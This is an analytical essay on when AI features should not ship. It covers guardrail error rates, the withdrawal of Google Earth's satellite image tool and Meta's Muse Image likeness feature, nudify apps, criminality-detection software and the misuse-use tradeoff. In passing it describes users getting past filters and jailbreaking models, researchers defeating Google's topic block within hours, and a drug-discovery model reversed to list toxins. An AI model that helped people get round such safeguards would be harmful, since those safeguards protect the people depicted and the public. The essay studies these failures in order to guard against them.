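# When an AI capability or product should not ship, even with guardrails

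## Capabilities, products and guardrails

In July 2026 Meta and Google each launched an AI image feature and withdrew it within days. Meta shut down a tool for making pictures out of public Instagram accounts three days after launch (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*). Google removed an image generator from Google Earth after one day. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, traced both cases to a two-year habit of putting generative AI into every product and shipping it fast.

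When a feature of an AI system looks dangerous, the developer more often keeps it and adds a guardrail, which is any measure that limits harmful use without removing the ability itself, such as a request filter or an age check. When Google withdrew its satellite image AI tool, it said it was rolling the feature back "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails" (AFP, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, The Straits Times, 2026). This assumes that some guardrail would be strong enough, which is probably true for many AI features. Critics argue that for others no guardrail is enough, and the developer should drop the feature or hold the model back. People who argue about a launch are often talking about different things, so it helps to separate them first.

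### One image model, two products

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or depicting a real person. A model is the trained network that has the capability, usually along with many others. A product concept specifies what a product built on the model offers, to whom, and with what defaults. A company can quickly drop a product concept without changing the model.

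Google's image model Nano Banana 2 shows the difference. It makes and edits realistic pictures from typed instructions. When Google released the model on 26 February 2026, Raisinghani's *Nano Banana 2* (2026) listed the products that would run on it, including the Gemini chatbot, Google Search, the video tool Flow and Google Ads' suggestions to advertisers. Google paired the model with SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect, and Content Credentials, a record of how the file was made.

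Five months later Google added the same model to Google Earth. According to the help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the user opens a project and clicks "create image", the software captures the current map view as the base picture, and the user types what should change. In the launch post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) suggested generating images of Pompeii as it looked in 78 A.D., a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo, and a lakefront cabin "nestled perfectly in the actual landscape". Anyone using Google Earth on the web, anywhere in the world, could try it.

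On 31 July, AFP used Google's Earth AI feature to make fake satellite pictures of a bomb crater in Russia, a blast in Paris, an Iranian nuclear site and an Islamic State group training camp in Syria, The Straits Times reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes placing a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Google's protections were switched on in both cases, and Google had said that it prevented image creation on harmful topics. *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) reports that the pictures never appeared on the map other users saw and that each carried a SynthID watermark.

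The capability was not new, since a user could presumably have given Gemini a screenshot of a satellite photo and asked it to add a crater. Fakes of this kind were already circulating. Early in the US war with Iran, an AI-altered satellite image of a destroyed American base drew millions of views, The Straits Times noted. The Earth button made such fakes quicker to produce, because the user already had the right base picture, and it put them in a product that people trust to be factual. Users of chatbots and image generators generally understand that they are making fiction, Hong observed, whereas Google Earth has served for nearly two decades as a record of the physical world. Open-source investigators, who work from public material, check events on the ground against satellite images, WNYC reported. "Google spent 20 years building the reference the world checks against", wrote the digital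 investigations expert Henk Van Ess. He also worried that an official could now dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI, which requires only that people know the tool exists.

Nobody could have measured that last effect in a single day, and some of the criticism went too far. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images from conflicts, wrote that spreading false information was the tool's primary and "perhaps only" practical use. That is hard to reconcile with the teachers and architects in the launch post, or with the geospatial professionals who, Google said, were already using it for useful purposes. But the critics' objection to the product concept did not depend on that claim, and Google could address the objection without giving up the model. A week after the withdrawal, Hong still described Nano Banana as part of the Gemini chatbot.

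### How guardrails work, and two ways they err

Testing a capability and testing a guardrail are separate jobs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does both for the most severe kinds of misuse. Testers first run the model without protections on tasks that stand in for the harm. If the model cannot do them, the developer can argue that it is safe because it lacks the capability, without relying on guardrails. If it can, the developer adds protections, and a red team, whose job is to attack the system, tries to get at the capability anyway. The red team gets extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort. Shah and colleagues concede that such tests show how hard the capability is to reach, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

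Developers have eight main kinds of guardrail to choose from, and often stack several:

- Trained refusals: in a late stage of training the developer teaches the model to turn harmful requests down. A user may still get through with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round that training.
- Classifiers: separate software scores each request, and often each output, for the probability of harm. The system blocks anything above a cut-off.
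- Age prediction: software estimates a user's age from signals such as the account's behaviour and moves likely minors to a restricted version.
- Regional blocks: the service works out the user's country, usually from the network address, and switches the feature off there. Routing the connection through another country defeats the simpler versions.
- Opt-outs: the feature covers everyone by default, and people who do not want their face or work in it have to tell the company.
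- Payment walls: only paying accounts get the feature, which puts a price on abuse and ties each account to a means of payment.
- Vetted access: the company checks who the users are and what they want the capability for, and gives it only to those who pass.
- Monitoring after the fact: staff or software go through records of use and suspend accounts. By then the first harmful output already exists.

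Shah and colleagues also list capability suppression, which means removing the dangerous ability from the model. This would not be a guardrail in the sense used here, because the model would no longer have the ability. They say suppression has been technically elusive so far and may harm beneficial uses too much to be practical.

Every guardrail can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful requests, or of barred users, that it lets through. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests, or of permitted users, that it blocks. For example, a filter that lets through 10 of 200 harmful requests and blocks 300 of 10,000 harmless ones has a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent.

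With a given classifier, a developer can usually reduce the rate of missed misuse only by blocking more legitimate requests. AFP got the Earth tool to produce fake images, including one of floods across Bangladesh. A hoaxer and an engineer planning a flood barrier could both use that picture, and they might well type the same prompt to get it. A stricter cut-off stops both. To stop only the hoaxer, the developer needs either a better classifier or some information about the user. Vetted access relies on the second approach.

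### The range of release decisions

Guardrails are one option among several. The table runs from the least restrictive decision to the most.

| Decision | What the public gets | What holds the harm down |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | The capability as it is | Users' own restraint, and the law |
| Ship with guardrails | The capability, minus what the guardrails block | A low enough miss rate |
| Ship to vetted users | Nothing, unless they pass the check | The quality of the check, and the honesty of those who pass |
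| Remove one feature | The model in its other products | The lack of an equally easy route through those products |
| Withhold the model | Nothing | The developer's own security and conduct |
| Never build it | Nothing | The absence of the capability, at this developer |

This order is rough, because removing a feature is harsher than vetting for people who wanted that feature but much milder for everyone else who uses the model. On 31 July, Google went from shipping with guardrails to removing one feature, and said in the same statement that it meant to return with stricter guardrails (Schenck, 2026, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*).

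A developer can reverse most of these decisions, though only for future use. The exception is releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can try to remove the trained refusals and run the model without any filter.

### Designing the hazard out first

Engineers who design machinery try such measures in a settled order. *Safety of machinery* (2010), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes three kinds of protective measure. Inherently safe design removes a hazard, or reduces the risk from it, by changing the machine itself, for instance by making a gap too narrow for a finger to enter. Safeguarding puts a barrier or protective device between the person and the hazard. Information for use covers warnings, signs and the manual. The standard defines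 safeguarding as protection against hazards that "cannot reasonably be eliminated" and risks that safe design cannot reduce far enough, so safe design comes first.

The order is based on experience. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) says that protection built into the machine is likely to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions. ISO merged this earlier edition into the 2010 text without technical change.

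ISO also expects designers to look beyond the use they have in mind. Before anything else they have to set out the limits of the machine, including its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Fake bomb craters fit that description well. (The headline on Schenck's article called Google's reasons for the withdrawal "depressingly predictable".)

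Workplace safety has a more detailed version of the rule. The US CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks five kinds of action by general effectiveness. Elimination comes first because it prevents any exposure. The others, in order, are substitution of something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and limits on access, and protective equipment for the worker. The CDC notes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. For an AI feature, the design stage is before launch.

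Google's protections in Earth ranked low on these scales. The block on harmful topics was a safeguard, and researchers got past it within hours. The watermark and the written policy against misinformation were closer to information for use. By the CDC's criteria, an engineering control works best when it needs minimal action from the user, but the watermark worked only if a viewer suspected the picture and ran it through Google's checking tools. The Federation of American Scientists objected that casual viewers won't do this. Visible labels might have worked better, though perhaps not by much. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that in her ongoing research, ordinary disclaimers often failed to dissuade people from following harmful AI advice. Her research is on factual errors in chatbots' text, so it is only suggestive for satellite pictures.

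European Union legislation follows the same order. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where they can, then protect against the remaining risks, then inform users about any that are left. Article 9 of the AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal) applies the same idea to high-risk AI systems, a class that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", add mitigation and control measures for risks they cannot eliminate, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable.

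Machines are an imperfect model for AI. ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, but a faked satellite image mostly does other kinds of harm. A guard on a metal press also protects people who want to avoid injury, while a guardrail on an AI model often has to stop someone who is trying to defeat it. Shah and colleagues treat the user as the adversary in their account of misuse. If anything, this makes safeguarding weaker for AI than for presses and strengthens the case for designing hazards out.

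However, a hazard sometimes cannot be removed without removing the product's function. A table saw needs a blade that cuts wood, and the same blade can cut fingers. ISO therefore asks for the greatest *practicable* reduction of risk, and it lists the machine's ability to do its job among the things to take into account, though after safety. Similarly, an AI model that finds software flaws for people who repair them will find the same flaws for people who want to break in. The rule therefore allows a developer to keep some dangerous capabilities, but the developer must consider removal first and treat the guardrail as a fallback that has to be good enough.

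A guardrail may be inadequate because it blocks what the product is for along with the harm, or because it works as intended and still lets too much harm through. If a filter can't make a feature safe enough, a warning label is unlikely to. The only option left is to go back to the first step and design the hazard out, by dropping the feature, holding back the model or never building it.

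## Harm that is part of a product's purpose

Some products do harm when people use them exactly as the maker intended. Any measure that blocks this "built-in harm" (a working label, not a legal or engineering term) also blocks the product's purpose. Built-in harm can usually be detected by asking what would be left of the product if a guardrail blocked all of the harm and nothing else.

A table saw that could never injure anyone would keep nearly all of its value, because it would still cut wood and nobody buys a saw for the injuries. But if a perfect guardrail were added to an app that sells nude pictures of people who never agreed to them, the app would have nothing left to sell, because the pictures themselves are the harm.

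The argument against shipping such an app has three premises:

1. The harm occurs when people use the product as intended.
2. Any measure that stops the harm stops that use as well.
3. The remaining uses are few, or people can get them elsewhere.

Therefore the product should not ship.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because none of the premises is about how bad the harm is. A program that draws cruel caricatures of politicians may upset its targets every time it works, but hardly anyone would want to withdraw it. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the harm falls on people who have not accepted it and outweighs what the users gain. This is easy to grant for undressing apps, but most of the dispute over the Instagram feature that Meta withdrew in July 2026 is about whether it is true.

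The other premises can fail too. The first depends on what counts as intended. Terms of service are weak evidence of this because a company can write anything in them. Better evidence comes from the data it trained the software on, the pictures on its front page, the default settings, and the features it charges extra for. A harm is not built in just because a designer could foresee the misuse, even when that misuse is common. The second premise fails if a check can separate the harmful uses from harmless ones that serve the same purpose. The third depends partly on how many uses remain, but even a few might matter a great deal to the people who use the product that way.

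### Apps that undress people in photographs

An undressing app, or nudifier, turns an uploaded photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude by replacing the clothes with a guess at the body underneath. Operators typically start from image models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that DeepNude, an early app from 2019, could not make images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women.

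*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look at how operators present these apps. The researchers collected sites from campaign groups' lists and "top apps" articles, and ended up with 20 that still worked in July 2024. They went through each site as a new customer would, recording its content, features and prices. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to such a site. Their findings therefore cover what the operators advertise, which may differ from what the software delivers.

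Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Seventeen showed women in some state of nudity on the landing page, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. The average price at the cheapest paid tier was 31 cents a picture, excluding one site where human "experts" did the work. Ten operators said in their terms of service that users need the consent of the person in the picture, and seven of those repeated this at the age check or before the software generated an image. The other ten did not require consent, and no operator verified it.

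The advertising makes the intended use fairly plain. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) quotes one site that offered to show "any Girl clothless with the click of a button". Another addressed users who don't dare talk to the person they love and told them to upload her photo instead. Such users have presumably not asked for her consent.

Gibson and colleagues describe what a serious consent check might involve: identity documents to prove age, human review of every upload, and repeated face matching of the kind that the subscription site OnlyFans uses. If these operators had a perfect check, their remaining customers would be adults who want fake nudes of themselves or of a willing partner. Such people exist, and the researchers accept that their use is legitimate. But most of them could take real photos instead, and none of the 20 operators had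 made any effort to serve only them. The study did not measure how many uploads had the subject's consent, so the third premise rests on a strong inference from design and marketing.

Weaker guardrails, such as labelling the pictures as fake, do not address the main harm, which is humiliation rather than deception. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), the pictures often already carry a watermark, an "AI-generated" label or a caption saying that they do not show the named person. A picture can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that users commonly posted such pictures to humiliate the woman in public. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher and herself a target, wrote that the deeper purpose is to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women", as Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner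 year* reports. On seven of Gibson's 20 sites, the operator put a watermark on the output and sold its removal with the most expensive subscription.

The market has probably grown since that study. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 websites where users could turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Together the sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month. The count covers more than single-purpose undressing apps because it includes face-swap tools, clothes changers and general editors that lacked safeguards, but operators or promoters advertised most of the tools as undressing apps. Of the 163 sites accessible from the UK, two verified that users were adults.

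All four premises hold here, or near enough. Some lawmakers have moved to ban these tools as a type.

### Muse Image, with and without consent

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image model inside its Meta AI chatbot. One feature let a user type the name of a public Instagram account and put its owner into a generated picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reports that the feature worked on any adult with a public account, that Meta did not notify the people depicted, and that anyone who objected had to opt out. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, a CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague did not know until someone told her.

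Meta defended the feature by pointing to filters it had designed to block "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people". Whether perfect filters would have made the feature acceptable depends on what counts as the harm. If the harm is sexual or defamatory pictures, a perfect filter would have left nearly the whole feature intact, including pictures of pirates, postcards, and friends in front of the Eiffel Tower. If the harm is that a company lets strangers use a person's face without asking, a perfect filter would have had to block every picture of someone who hadn't agreed. Meta had asked nobody, so at launch the filter would have blocked every picture except those of users who picked their own account.

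The critics objected mostly to the lack of permission. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted "clear, documented consent" before any third party used a person's likeness, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. The law firm CMS observed in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that the underlying technology was not particularly novel, and traced the objections to the missing notice, the default setting and the chance that scammers would impersonate people.

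The harm was built in, because the feature as Meta designed it used people without asking them. It is less clear whether the harm was serious enough to justify withdrawing the feature. Putting someone's face on a pirate is a small thing, and people have drawn strangers without permission for centuries. But the feature worked at enormous scale, and the people depicted could not see what others had made of them. Meta said it had meant "to give people control" over whether others could use their public content. An opt-out gives control only to people who know they need it, and Meta did not notify account holders when others used their content.

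The fourth premise may not need settling, because Meta could easily have kept most of the feature's purpose by asking people for consent before others used their likeness. The Decoder's *Meta kills Muse Image feature that let anyone generate AI photos* notes that Sora, OpenAI's discontinued video app, had let people create a likeness of themselves and allow others to use it. Under such a rule, a perfect guardrail would still leave a real product, because friends could make pictures of each other and performers could let fans use their likeness. The second premise then fails, since the consent check stops the harm without stopping the use.

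A consent rule does not prevent all of the harm. Someone may open an account in another person's name and agree on their behalf. A person who consents to being depicted as a pirate has not agreed to advertise a diet pill, which is presumably why CAA also asked that artists be able to set restrictions and monitor use. People also change their minds, and CMS noted that it was uncertain whether Meta would delete existing pictures of a person who opted out. The developer has to find out how often these failures happen.

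A consent check would do much less to fix an undressing app. Few people seem likely to keep using the app with such a check, and the check would create a new danger because the operator would have to store identity documents alongside nude pictures of the same people. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that central consent checks in general carry a privacy risk.

### The same edit in a general tool

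Meta withdrew the tagging feature but kept the rest of Muse Image. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) still suggests that people restore an old family photo, erase a stranger from a holiday picture or try on a hairstyle. A user could presumably still save a photo from someone's Instagram page and upload it. But Meta removed the one-step route to another person's face and the suggestion that using it was normal.

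A general image editor can do harm even though harm isn't part of its purpose. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by WIRED that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis, and that users of X had got the chatbot Grok to make thousands of sexualised images. Whether harm is part of a product's purpose is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does. A popular editor with weak filters may hurt more people than an undressing app with few customers. But even a perfect guardrail would leave almost all of the editor's uses intact, so improving its filters would still leave a product worth having.

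Clothes changers are an intermediate case. Fashion companies use them to show a coat on a customer, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue lists them among the tools that people misuse to make sexual images. If a perfect guardrail blocked all such misuse, the product could still show coats on customers, so it passes. If the company then adds a one-tap lingerie option for any uploaded photo, that option must be assessed separately, by asking what a perfect guardrail would leave of it.

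### Are tools neutral?

An old objection holds that tools are neutral and only people's uses of them can be wrong. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view in his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argued that values belong to people, and that inspecting an object or its plans reveals dimensions and materials but no values. On this view, when a man uploads a photo of his colleague to an undressing app, the only wrong is his use of it.

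Langdon Winner, a political theorist, had taken the opposite side in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His most famous example is a group of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had kept them low to block buses, which shut out poor and black people who relied on buses. Historians have since disputed the story, but the general point doesn't depend on it. A design can determine who benefits and who suffers before any user makes a choice. DeepNude is arguably a clearer example than the bridges, since no user, whatever their intentions, could have used it to undress a man in a photo.

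For the decision to ship, though, Pitt's and Winner's views are closer than they seem. Pitt can accept that a developer had a bad purpose and made something to serve it, and the argument from built-in harm requires only that. The argument is about a choice that people at a company make, so it would hold even if software contained no values.

Jeremy Howard applies the objection to AI models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), where he compares general-purpose models with computers and pens. He argues that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm, and that a model harms no one until somebody uses it, so lawmakers should regulate uses and leave development alone. He adds that toolmakers don't normally get in trouble when someone else does something bad with a general-purpose tool.

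This seems right about built-in harm in general models. Other people built undressing apps on Stable Diffusion, but that did not make Stable Diffusion an undressing app. The argument applies only to general tools, though. Howard supports rules for high-risk applications and wants those most responsible for real harms to be directly liable. An undressing site is a narrow application, so his position is consistent with the case against the site. The two differ on whether some general models are too dangerous to release, which depends on how much harm gets past the guardrails, not on what the model is for.

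### How broadly to describe the product

An objection that is harder to answer is that the verdict depends on how the product is described. With a perfect guardrail, an undressing app would still have many uses if it were described as an "image editor", while an ordinary photo editor would have none if it were described as a "machine for faking photographs". Both sides chose their descriptions this way in the dispute over Google Earth, where critics described a generator of false satellite pictures and Google described a way to imagine places.

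A product has no single correct description, but the facts narrow the choice. A critic should describe what the product adds to what the company already offers. In Meta's case, that was the ability to tag any public account, not the general image tool. The description should also match the button, default setting, advertisement and price that customers see. Operators of undressing sites describe their own products in terms that leave little room for a kinder reading. It also helps to ask what a customer who never harms anyone would lose if the product disappeared.

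Google Earth is different because the harm comes after the edit, when someone passes the picture off as real. A perfect guardrail would stop only the users who meant to do that, and teachers and architects could keep using the tool. So the harm isn't part of the tool's purpose, and the case against the tool depends on how much deception real guardrails let through.

### Products that cannot do what they promise

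Some vendors and researchers have offered software that supposedly detects criminality from a person's face. The obvious harm is a false accusation. A guardrail that blocked only the wrong results would need a way to tell who is a criminal, and a face does not reveal that, so the guardrail would end up blocking every result. That would leave nothing of the product, as with products whose purpose is harmful, but false accusation was never this product's purpose. A police force that bought the software would want accurate results, which it cannot provide.

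*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls such tasks conceptually impossible, meaning that the data has no plausible connection to what is being predicted. Its main example is a 2020 paper in which Harrisburg University researchers claimed to infer criminality from facial images "with no racial bias". In an open letter, the Coalition for Critical Technology replied that the only plausible link between appearance and crime comes from bias in the category of "criminality" itself.

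Emotion recognition is a harder case. A camera can detect a smile, but the vendor goes further by treating the smile as a reading of what the person feels. Raji and colleagues quote the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who object that vendors use questionable lists of emotions and wrongly assume that expressions mean the same thing in every culture. This objection rules out the strong claims, but it does not show that facial expressions carry no information. Raji and colleagues concede that objections of this type sometimes rest on contested grounds and may need further evidence of failure. The European Union has banned emotion recognition in some settings while that debate continues.

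Raji and colleagues argue more broadly that critics of AI too often assume the product works. People can weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, but when a product doesn't work, the decision is "a much simpler calculation", because there are no benefits to weigh. They started from a journalists' database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. The harm could be severe. Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud falsely flagged over 20,000 cases, and one of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy.

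These counts don't show how often AI products fail, since the researchers chose cases because they were failures. Most of the categories also don't support a decision never to ship. For example, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector because a user could accidentally switch off the alarm by waving a hand, which is a reason to repair the detector. Only the impossible tasks give a reason to abandon the product concept, and even among these, Raji and colleagues distinguish tasks that are impossible in practice, which may depend on who is building the product and where. They think many predictive policing tools are impossible in this practical sense, because accurate data on when and where crimes occur does not exist and never will.

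Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a broader claim about software that decides people's futures. By predictive optimization they mean the use of machine learning to predict something about an individual's future and then to make a decision about that individual on the strength of the prediction. One example is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications, and studied eight of the most consequential. Against these they set seven objections, which they consider inherent to the method:

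- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A judge may set higher bail because the software predicts reoffending, and the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.
- Developers predict something they can measure in place of what they care about, such as arrests in place of crimes.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the tool will judge. A lender knows who repaid only among those who got loans.
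- Much of what happens in a person's life is unpredictable. A simple model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Error rates differ between groups in ways that adjusting the algorithm cannot fix.
- People need a way to challenge mistakes, and a proper appeals process uses up the savings that justified the software.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

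The fifth objection is partly arithmetic. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool catches 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group, it flags 375 people, 75 of them wrongly, so its false-alarm rate is 15 percent of the 500 who would not have reoffended. In the second, it flags 150 people, 30 of them wrongly, so the rate is just under 4 percent of the 800 who would not have reoffended. When reoffending rates differ between groups, only a tool that makes no mistakes can have all three measures equal.

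Wang and colleagues found evidence for all seven objections in each of the eight applications, though in more than half of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial or circumstantial. They attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of published research. That is plausible, but it also means the pattern is less certain than evidence in all 56 combinations would suggest. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show that a new system avoids the seven objections, rather than critics having to prove harm each time. They offer 27 questions for assessing this.

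Wang and colleagues' argument resembles the argument from built-in harm in one respect. They say that developers cannot fix the flaws without losing what made the approach attractive, which was cheap, accurate and fair decisions from existing data. For example, a lender could run experiments to learn which loan terms actually help people repay, but would then have to wait years for the results. The arguments differ because the product's purpose here is respectable, and the objection is that the product fails at that purpose and hurts people in the process.

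A tool that works badly may still be better than the alternative, which complicates the simple calculation of Raji and colleagues. Human judges are also inconsistent and biased. The software is not obviously better, since people with little or no training in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS in a study that Wang and colleagues cite. But the comparison has to be made case by case, and Wang and colleagues allow for exceptions. They see little wrong with a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements. They set a higher bar where the stakes are severe, where the decision imposes a burden such as detention, and where the person cannot go elsewhere. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its faults in place or cause other serious harm.

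There is often an alternative. For scarce goods such as college places and research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which sets a minimum standard and then draws at random among everyone who meets it. They would not use a lottery to set bail.

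## How much harm a working guardrail leaves

A product can have a good purpose, do what it promises and carry sensible guardrails, and still hurt too many people, as the image tool in Google Earth may have done. The harm that still happens with the guardrails working as they actually do is called residual harm. In its simplest form it is the product of three numbers:

*residual harm = harmful attempts × miss rate × harm per success*

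Guardrails also have a cost, because they turn away people who meant no harm:

*cost of false alarms = harmless requests × false-alarm rate × value lost per blocked request*

A developer can estimate the two error rates by testing the guardrail. The other numbers depend on who uses the product and what they use it for, so the same guardrail can be good enough for one product and useless for another.

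### A filter that catches 99 percent

In an example with invented numbers, an AI service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1 percent, or 10,000, are harmful. A filter catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the 9,990,000 harmless ones. Every day, 100 harmful requests succeed and the filter blocks 99,900 harmless ones. About ten in every eleven blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter is quite accurate, because harmful requests are so rare.

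Whether 100 successes a day is tolerable depends on the harm each one does. If the harmful requests are for insulting limericks about colleagues, few people would want to close the service over 100 a day. But the same filter might instead let through 100 workable recipes for a nerve agent each day. If one in 100,000 people who get a recipe carries out an attack that kills 1,000, the service would cause about one attack every three years, or an average of one death a day.

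The formula uses a miss rate per request, but people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company may suspend the account long before the hundredth, but a determined user still does much better than the average suggests. The people who get through may also be the ones most able to act on the answer, though they may need the help least.

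Nobody can prove that a fixed set of filters will stop every user, because users can keep rewording, splitting or disguising a request until they find a version the designers did not foresee. This is a weak reason for withholding a product, since it applies equally to a limerick service and a nerve agent service. If it were enough, no general-purpose model could ship. The developer still has to ask how many people get past the filters, how much effort it takes them, and what happens next. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also fix a weakness once someone finds it.

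### Preventing misuse and preserving use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, the person misusing AI needs the capability and whatever else the misuse requires, such as chemicals or convincing social media accounts. The misuse then causes harm, for instance when people see a fake picture and believe it. Finally, others respond. A government or company can intervene at each stage by restricting the capability, limiting the harm with measures like labels and spam filters, or punishing the culprit afterwards.

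Their idea of restricting a capability covers most guardrails, because it includes filters, identity checks and limits on computing power as well as never building the model.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act at the later stages, when more facts are available. A developer often can't tell a criminal from a security tester by the question, but the police can look at what the person did with the answer. Nearly all attempts to stop bad uses also hinder good ones. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and assess it by multiplying two ratios.

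The first, the Value Ratio, compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use. The other, the Targetedness Ratio, compares how much the measure reduces misuse with how much it reduces use. The paper's text defines this second ratio the wrong way round, but in its equation a higher number is better. When the two ratios multiplied together exceed 1, the measure prevents more harm than the benefit it removes.

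In the invented example, there is about one misuse for every thousand legitimate uses, and the filter is 99 times as likely to stop a misuse as a legitimate use. It therefore stops about ten legitimate uses for every misuse. The service is better off with the filter only if an average misuse does more than about ten times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good.

This compares the filter with no filter, but a developer deciding whether to ship must also compare the filtered product with no product. With the filter, the service still answers 9,890,100 harmless requests a day, while 100 harmful ones succeed. On these numbers, it does more harm than good only if one misuse is worse than about 98,900 average uses are good. Shipping without the filter is therefore best if one misuse outweighs fewer than 10 average uses, shipping with it is best between 10 and 98,900, and not shipping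 is best above that. Nobody can measure harm and benefit precisely enough to classify a real product near a boundary, but the boundaries are so far apart that a guess to the nearest power of ten may often be enough. The calculation assumes that users couldn't do the same harm with other tools. It also assumes that benefits to some people can offset harm to others, which many people would reject for the worst harms.

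Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability itself when measures at the later stages are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted. They do not set a numerical threshold. Toxin design meets these conditions fairly well. In 2021 two researchers took a drug discovery program that penalised toxic molecules, reversed that setting, and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending the public against an unknown poison is hard, and punishment comes too late for the victims. Anderljung and Hazell would therefore keep such programs on a company's servers with a toxicity filter, and let researchers who need the dangerous outputs apply for approval.

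In spear phishing, a fraudster writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim. The message can look just like a marketing email, so a filter on the AI model would also block a lot of legitimate business use. Email providers can screen incoming messages whether or not an AI wrote them, and Anderljung and Hazell think this screening may be the most effective intervention.

The targeting condition no longer applies when a capability does more harm than good overall. A restriction that destroys the product's entire value is then "a blessing, not a curse". Their example is DeepNude, the undressing app, among "certain capabilities that we simply should prefer not to exist". The argument from built-in harm reaches the same verdict by looking at the product's purpose. This one weighs harms and benefits, so in principle it could also condemn a product with an excellent purpose if enough harm got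 through.

### What later work has measured

Anderljung and Hazell didn't estimate the tradeoff and asked other researchers to do so, but they guessed that prompt filters on image generators would produce "many more false positives than true positives". They may well be right, but the invented filter also produces ten false positives for every true positive, and it would still be worth having if the harm were serious.

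Researchers have since measured error rates much more often than harm or lost value. False alarms can be very rare in ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter system from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that Anthropic ran in the background on a month of live requests and that would have refused 0.05 percent of them. At that rate, the invented service would turn away about 5,000 requests a day instead of nearly 110,000. The successor saves compute by using a lightweight check to screen all traffic and sending only about 5.5 percent of it to a more careful classifier.

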